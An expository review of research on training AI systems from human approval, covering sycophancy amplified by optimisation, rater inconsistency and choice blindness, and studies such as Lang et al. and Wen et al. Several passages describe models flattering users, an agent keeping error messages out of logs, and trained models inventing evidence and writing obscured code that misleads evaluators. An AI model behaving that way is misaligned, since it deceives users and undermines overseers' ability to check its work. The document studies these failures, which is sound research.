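| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

The raters behind these rewards needn't be very biased. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point gap in reward means that they pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time and the correction 38% of the time. Yet a strongly optimised system gives the correction only 4% of the time.

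The change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is small when the original model almost never agrees with the error. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively protects it. This is true when the change is measured in percentage points, but the relative increase can be large. With the same rewards, a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at strength 4.

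Strong pressure can also have the opposite effect from weak pressure, because the exponential weights depend heavily on the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, earn 5. Agreement earns 0.5 on average, so weak pressure reduces the share of answers that agree, from 30% to 29% at strength 0.1. At strength 1, that share rises to 71%, nearly all of it from the persuasive answers. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only the early stages of training, would expect sycophancy to fall.

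### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To connect the reward gap to raters, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, and they average this over all such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

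If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the reward gap. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, can't create a gap between the groups.

The sign of $B$ depends on how decisively each kind of answer wins as well as how often. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about $-0.1$ because the decisive loss in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow wins in the other nine. Weak training pressure would therefore favour correction. If the choices don't fit the formula, $B$ can have the wrong sign, but a positive $B$ that is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs still predicts a gap in favour of agreement.

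The bias favours whatever the user already believes. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a political dispute doesn't remove it, because raters can favour answers that agree with the user on either side. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

To see how often rewards favour agreement, they used factual questions to which earlier researchers had added a user's view. Some prompts suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), while others challenged a reply the model had already given. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers intended to support the user and 64 intended to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human choices. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40%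 of prompts, and the proportion was similar for all three reward models.

This figure has weaknesses. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may do better. The instruction to support the user may also have made the answers warmer or more confident, and the team didn't control for sentiment or length, so part of the gap may reflect style. One prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so it didn't involve a factual mistake.

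The team then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had scored higher than those that didn't. They then had a different language model write $N$ answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. When $N$ is large, selection depends almost entirely on the answers with the highest rewards. With ten answers, one at the 90th percentile of reward is about 200 times as likely to be chosen as one at the median.

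The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so some relationship was to be expected. But the gap came from answers written to instructions, and it might not have predicted anything about answers that another model wrote without them. The team also compared that other model with a version further trained with reinforcement learning, and the trained version was more sycophantic. This comparison covers only one pair of models and is weaker evidence about the cause.

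### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at every strength. This cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%, the rate before training, but no lower. Among systems that agree no more often than the original model, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

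The team didn't train a system with the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single one for all prompts that contain false beliefs. To apply it, a developer needs a program that detects agreement, including implied agreement, and training may produce answers whose agreement the program misses. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false. If that knowledge comes only from raters, the penalty fails on the misconceptions they share with users.

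### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters in this analysis see the whole answer, but when a system acts on a computer or in the world, they may see only a log, a summary or a picture from one camera. Lang and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on approval in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that raters infer what happened from what they can see, and choose accordingly.

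Call the true value of a way of behaving $J$. Raters sometimes overestimate it, by an average amount $O$, and sometimes underestimate it, by an average amount $U$. Its apparent value, which training maximises, is

$$J_{\text{apparent}} = J + O - U$$

If training settles on behaviour that is truly worse than the best available, that behaviour's apparent value must still be at least as high. $O - U$ must therefore be larger than it is for the best behaviour, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They use *overjustification* for behaviour that gives up real value to make raters underestimate it less.

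An invented example, similar to one of theirs, has an agent that installs software while a rater reads its log.

| What the agent does | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs everything and reports briefly | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Installs everything important, documents each step at length | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fails in part and keeps the error messages out of the log | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

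The rater ranks the best behaviour last because a short log leaves them unsure whether the job is done. Training would favour hiding the errors, or the needless documentation if the rater always saw error messages. Both results can occur even with a careful rater and an agent that does not intend to deceive anyone.

The analysis assumes that raters don't change how they interpret what they see, although people who discovered that agents hide errors would presumably trust a clean log less. A developer who knows exactly what raters could see and how they interpret it can sometimes infer the true values from their choices. Lang and colleagues proved that in other cases, different sets of values would produce identical choices, so more feedback of the same kind can't distinguish them.

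### Pressure towards the truth

The same mathematics predicts that training can also improve accuracy. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, corrections scored higher than agreement, and stronger selection made the answers more accurate. If the rewards in the worked example are swapped, so that corrections receive a reward of 1 and agreement 0.5, the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 14% at strength 2 and to 5% at strength 4. Optimisation increases whatever the reward favours, so training does not always make approval less accurate.

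However, improvement on most prompts can hide deterioration on others. Suppose raters prefer agreement on 35% of prompts, as in the original example, and prefer correction by the same margin on the other 65%. At strength 4, the system agrees with 76% of the errors on the first group of prompts and 5% on the rest. Its overall rate of agreement is still 30%, so a test that reported only that rate would show no change from before training, even though most of the agreement now occurs where raters preferred it.

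Drift penalties offer some protection, since they set the strength $k$. But they measure drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and agreeing instead of correcting adds little of it. In the example, going from 30% to 76% agreement produces a divergence of 0.45, and going to 100% produces 1.2. Even picking the best of four answers can produce 0.64. A penalty strict enough to prevent the rise in agreement would therefore also prevent much of the intended improvement from training.

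Some errors in the reward do no harm, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the usual family of algorithms for reinforcement learning in language models. In the simplest case, it raises the underlying score of an answer $y$, which determines its probability, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is how often the model currently gives that answer and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Common answers therefore gain ground faster than rare ones. Suppose an excellent answer earns 1 and appears 1% of the time, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and appears 30% of the time, and all the others earn $-1$. The average reward is $-0.44$, so the mediocre answer's score grows about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's. Soon the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and training nearly stops.

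If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer $-1$, only the excellent answer is above average, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time when the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. They also identified errors that make little difference, such as misjudging an answer that the model almost never gives, or one whose reward is below average.

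Their proofs concern a simplified model with a single prompt, but experiments with small language models supported some of the practical implications. They trained a model to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. The model sometimes learned only the easier instruction when it received half the reward for each, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. On other pairs, partial credit worked as well or better.

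The team also trained four language models with 13 different reward models and used another reward model to judge quality. A reward model's accuracy in ranking answers poorly predicted how much a language model improved under it. A revised measure that ignored some of the harmless mistakes was usually a better predictor, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, where 1 is perfect. Predicting the effect of training on approval therefore requires knowing which answers its errors favour and how often the system already gives them, as well as how often approval is right.

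This analysis gives little reason to think that errors favouring agreement are harmless or beneficial. The beneficial errors give mediocre answers too little reward, whereas a bias towards agreement gives bad answers too much. Nor are those bad answers rare enough to make the bias harmless if the model already agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time, as in the worked example.

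## What raters' approvals contain before any training

Training on approval amplifies whatever raters favour, so its effects depend on what they already favour before training. Several recent studies have examined whether people stand by their verdicts and how often those verdicts are right.

### Choices that people fail to recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected. The workers pointed this out in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

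One pair of responses explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A worker chose the response that traced the name to Venus shining in the morning sky. The page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

This casts more doubt on the workers' explanations than on their choices. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the responses, so the training data records the choice a person made with both responses in view. Wu's workers could no longer see the other response when they gave their reasons, so to notice a swap they had to remember a text they had just read. Someone who thought both responses were fine had little reason to object. Some of the reasons also still reflected the original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the worker didn't report a swap but gave a reason that fitted the response they had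 really chosen. In 21% the reason fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell.

Leibniz never claimed that people can explain a good judgement, so this result doesn't contradict him. It is more worrying for developers who ask raters for written reasons as a safeguard, because in about a fifth of the reasons given in the swapped cases, workers defended a choice they hadn't made.

The sample was small. All 18 detections came from 11 people, and Wu's margin of error (86% to 94% unnoticed) treats the 200 cases as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Wu also didn't show anyone the same pair twice, which would have tested directly whether their choices were stable.

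Disagreement between people gives a rough limit on accuracy. Wu took the pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected, and the workers made the same choice as the original raters 56% of the time. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its raters about 63% of the time. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better. When two verdicts differ, exactly one of them is right, so if two groups agree on a share $c$ of pairs, their average accuracy is at most

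$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

This limit is 78% for Wu's workers and the original raters, and 82% for the researchers and the raters. If both groups are equally accurate and err independently, the figures fall to about 67% and 75%. For some pairs, though, the choice is presumably a matter of taste, and neither side is mistaken when they disagree.

### What random errors do to a reward model

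Wu also tested how much instability a reward model can tolerate, by flipping some of the choices in HH-RLHF at random before training on them. A short calculation shows what to expect. If raters pick the better response with probability $p$, and someone then flips a share $s$ of the choices, the better response wins with probability

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

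As long as fewer than half of the choices are flipped, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. With enough data, a reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks. The middle columns of the table show this for raters who start at 75%, and the last column shows the accuracy loss Wu measured in a small reward model tested on unflipped choices.

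| Choices flipped | Better response wins | Gap in reward | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | – |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In the calculated example, the gap halves when 23% of choices are flipped. Wu found that it halved at 16% in the small model and at 33% in a model about 23 times as large. A developer watching only the accuracy figure would have noticed little in either case.

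Random errors therefore mostly weaken the signal without redirecting it. Errors concentrated on close calls did much more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, almost none of the signal remained, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If people waver most over close calls, as seems likely, real instability does more harm than the table suggests.

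In a last experiment, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained with half of the choices flipped picked no better than chance, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the unflipped choices, so the experiment shows how much information about human choices the flips destroyed, but not whether those choices were right.

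### Ratings with no opinion behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings don't express a preference. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

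Some ratings reflect genuine preferences, which stay much the same when the question is asked again later or in other words. Others reflect constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. These contain some information, but a different wording could have produced a different verdict. A third kind are measurement artefacts, which come from the task itself, as when a rater misreads the instructions.

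Ghafouri and colleagues check whether a person's ratings stay consistent over time, across related items, and when the wording or order changes. These checks can't detect when raters understand the question differently from one another, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting.

The team applied some of these checks to PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help.

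The team sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given an identical exchange clearly different scores. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a view about, and 32% to be constructed preferences. For example, someone rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent ratings, not to PRISM as a whole.

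PluriHarms shows that wording can strongly affect raters' harm scores, but that raters still get much right. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Across all ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of scores stayed within 15 points of each other and 17% moved by more than 30. Where one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, raters clearly put the two in the wrong order in only 8% of cases. That is far better than guessing, but the result rests on only four pairs of prompts, and it measures agreement with the researchers, who decided which prompt in each pair was worse.

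Raters who were more consistent than the median scored requests 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the others did. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes harm ratings too permissive. Another possible explanation is that raters who score nearly every request between 90 and 100 look consistent because their scores can't differ by much. The filtered verdicts may therefore be stricter without being more accurate, and the team says nobody yet knows whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

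They also concede that many rating tasks probably do elicit stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. Their evidence comes from scores out of 100, and Christiano and colleagues had found that people are much more consistent when comparing two things than when scoring them. Ratings are likely to be least stable when a developer asks for a number on a contested matter, such as how politically neutral a reply is.

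### How much raters like agreement

A preference can be stable and still favour the wrong thing. The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023. They found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and looked for its source in human ratings.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or better written. A formula fitted to these features correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model. With the other features equal, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the strongest effects. But they were also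 more likely to choose a truthful response, and no single feature changed the chances by more than about six percentage points.

In a second, harsher test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that either agreed with the user or corrected the misconception. To make the false replies as persuasive as possible, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, still tended to prefer a correction that explained the mistake, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

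The reward model for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the false reply higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

A response that confirms a user's correct belief, however, should usually beat one that disputes it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated users' claims by whether they were correct. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public on responses to their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by raters in five countries. The table gives the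 share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
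| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Overall, raters preferred agreement only weakly, partly because the two responses they compared were often equally agreeable. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that corrected users who were wrong about such matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred agreement in such cases, which fits the idea that people judge less well when the question is their own. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause.

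Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement is too broad. That seems right if their grader is accurate. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test items, and two other graders gave overall results in the same direction.

A weak preference can matter once training amplifies it. When one response in HH-RLHF was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters showed the same preference when users were wrong, training at an optimisation strength of 4 would raise the share of errors a model agreed with from, say, 30% to 64%. Judging by the figures for wrong claims, this may happen with Chatbot Arena's voters but probably not with Community Alignment's raters.

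### People judging advice about their own lives

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have a stake in the answer, unlike Hutcheson's disinterested approver. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such people rate the answers they get. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which users of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

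Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. After the real conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version believed more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and rated the chatbot's quality about half a point higher than people who had talked to the critical version. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

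The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of error, because outsiders had already judged who was wrong. No outsider had judged the real conflicts, and the team explains in its 2025 preprint that it deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiments also left out neutral replies, because participants tended to read them as supportive. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of support. This distinction doesn't matter for training, because raters who give criticism low ratings teach a model to avoid it.

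Using online comments and advice columns as the human standard, Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The biologist Shaoshuai Meng raises questions about such standards in a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts reflect the norms of a particular community, and report similar results with crowdworkers as judges. The objection affects the estimate of how sycophantic the models are, but it doesn't explain why people preferred the reply that took their side.

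A rating at the end of a conversation also comes too early to reflect slower effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants. They report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up on the first day can't account for such a change.

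### Length and tone

Length, like sycophancy, might win a response approval it doesn't deserve. Wu's reward model scored longer responses slightly higher even before any flipping (a correlation of 0.16). This alone isn't evidence of a mistake, since a longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for.

A reward model's bias toward longer responses needn't come entirely from raters. When Wu flipped half of the raters' choices, the choices no longer contained any information about which response people preferred, yet the model trained on them still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That bias must have come from the model or the way it was trained. A developer who finds this bias in a reward model should therefore check the raters' choices before attributing it to the raters.

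In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the participants replies in a warm, human-like style and the other half replies in a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how participants rated the quality of the replies, whereas taking their side did. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human reply higher and trusted it more, although the text was the same. But believing that an AI had written it didn't make them any less likely to be swayed by a sycophantic reply.

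### Feeling faster and feeling taught

People also judge AI tools by how much the tools seem to help them, and this impression can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

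These specialists were judging work they had just done themselves. Completing a task tells a person little about how long it would have taken otherwise, so even an expert has little to compare their impression with. METR (2025) considered the evidence for this gap between perceived and actual speed stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero.

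The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up from February 2026, METR estimated that programmers who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks that AI probably sped up programmers by late 2025, but that the experiment couldn't show by how much, partly because programmers kept some tasks out of it. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group of how much AI had increased the value of their work. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so the earlier experiment doesn't establish that respondents were wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on their estimates alone.

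Students make a similar mistake when they judge how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned introductory physics students at Harvard to a polished lecture or to a class in which they worked on the problems themselves. Students who did the work learned more but felt they had learned less. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign of poor learning. If people judge chatbots' explanations the same way, they may prefer one that is easy to follow over one that makes them think, even when the second would teach them more.

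### Where approval is a good sign, and how to find out more

Approval seems most trustworthy when the quality being judged is visible in the response and the difference is large. People can usually tell which of two requests is more dangerous, and outsiders tend to recognise a well-explained correction even against a persuasive falsehood. Approval is less trustworthy about facts that raters can't check, and it seems least trustworthy about how a response affects the reader's own work, learning or relationships. Those effects are mostly invisible at the time, and the reader's wish to be right or to feel productive biases their judgment.

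Most of this evidence is about what people prefer, and much less is about how often their preferences are correct. To measure the false approval rate, researchers could collect questions whose answers specialists have already verified, and write a correct and a wrong response to each. Some wrong responses would agree with the user and others would not, and each would come in a short and a long version. Users with a stake in the question, outsiders and specialists would all judge the same responses, then judge some of them again two weeks later.

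Reversals in repeated judgements would limit how accurate raters could have been, just as disagreements between two groups of raters do, because one of two conflicting choices must be wrong. If people reversed 20% of their choices, they couldn't have been right more than 90% of the time on average. To measure a false approval rate of around 40% to within five percentage points, researchers would need each group to judge about 370 wrong responses. For personal advice, where no specialist knows the answer in advance, researchers would have to ask users again months later and find out what had happened to them.

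If specialists rarely approved wrong answers that were long and agreeable, while outsiders often did, developers could make approval more reliable by choosing raters who know the subject better. If specialists were reliable about other people's problems but not about their own, it would be more important to have someone other than the asker judge the answer.

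## What training on approval has done to AI systems

OpenAI's first strong results from training on approval of ordinary text came on a task where raters could see nearly everything they needed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They collected nearly 65,000 comparisons in which raters chose between two summaries.

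People compared the models' summaries with those supplied by the posts' writers. They preferred the summary from a fairly small model trained on approval 61% of the time, and the summary from a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, 43% of the time.

The models trained on approval wrote longer summaries, so the team checked whether length alone explained why people preferred them. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the trained models by about five percentage points, but people still chose the larger trained model's summaries over the writers' about 65% of the time. Raters also gave separate scores for accuracy (whether the statements in a summary appear in the post), coherence, and coverage of the important information. The trained models did better on all three, especially coverage. These scores are still human judgments, but a rater can easily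 check a one-sentence summary against a short post when the two are side by side.

In an earlier project at OpenAI, raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them how they were doing. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Because the project defined a good summary as one the researchers judged to be good, this agreement was a more direct check on the raters than it would be for a question about medicine.

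The gains depended on limiting the training. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models against an early reward model, with the drift penalty set at different strengths. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until higher predicted approval went with lower actual approval. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with a simulated rater. The raters in the Stiennon study were people, and their fresh judgments were enough to reveal the decline, as in the Pong failure.

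ROUGE, which automatically scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference summary, lost accuracy in a different way. It agreed with raters on 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the model trained on approval. Nobody had trained that model to score well on ROUGE, so a measure can evidently stop working just because the things it compares have changed. The summaries may have become too similar for a crude measure to separate.

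### The gains from InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, created InstructGPT by applying the method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, from short stories to lists of ideas. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

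A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. So the model had learned more than the quirks of some 40 contractors. But checks that didn't measure people's preferences provide better evidence.

On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from that text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Contractors marked the answers, but they could compare each one with the text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

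The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception on TruthfulQA, where it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet raters preferred it to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, because they were judging responses to customers' requests, not to trivia designed to trip a model up. Still, their strong preference would have been a poor guide to whether training had made the model more truthful.

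A developer who looked only at approval would also have missed some losses. Training made the models worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and at translation from French. The team recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text, but raters liked the models about equally with and without this change. Few customers asked for anything like those tests, so raters had little chance to notice the difference.

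It probably also helped that the contractors gave priority to helping the user during training, whereas the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The test was therefore stricter than the reward, even though many of the same people worked on both.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In both OpenAI projects, a careful rater could find many of the errors by reading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that take more time to check than raters had. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and people often cite it as evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead.

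The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages are about 5,000 tokens long. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answers. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and argue for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need several times as long just to read the passage.

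The programming problems came from APPS, a collection in which each problem has 34 tests on average. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.

The evaluators were qualified and had reason to be careful, since all of them earned more for correct verdicts. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the team had dropped applicants who blindly agreed with the model in a trial. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs.

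For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest APPS tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

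The models got hardly any more answers right after training, but evaluators approved of them more.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

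The false approval rate rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the comparison isn't distorted by one model failing on harder questions than the other.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If about half of the model's answers were correct, evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones, which puts the likelihood ratio below 1. But their verdicts on reading were weak evidence even before training, when they erred on more than 40% of the answers.

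The team ruled out the possibility that evaluators had spent less time on the trained model's work, or that a few easily misled people had produced the result. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and the reward.

After training, the models' wrong answers were more persuasive. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant quotations, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it defended the same answer throughout and invented evidence to support it, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. On one problem, its program passed 27% of the APPS tests and the original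 model's program passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

As a control, the team rewarded models for actual correctness instead. More of their answers were right, and the false approval rate rose much less. The harm therefore seems to come from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### What was missing from the training

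Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had intended to build on this experiment, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, to about 98% of the questions. Before this training, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time. This led them to examine the code, where they found several faults.

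The training code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, so the model received roughly the first tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The reward model built from verdicts on arguments had also learned from examples without the story.

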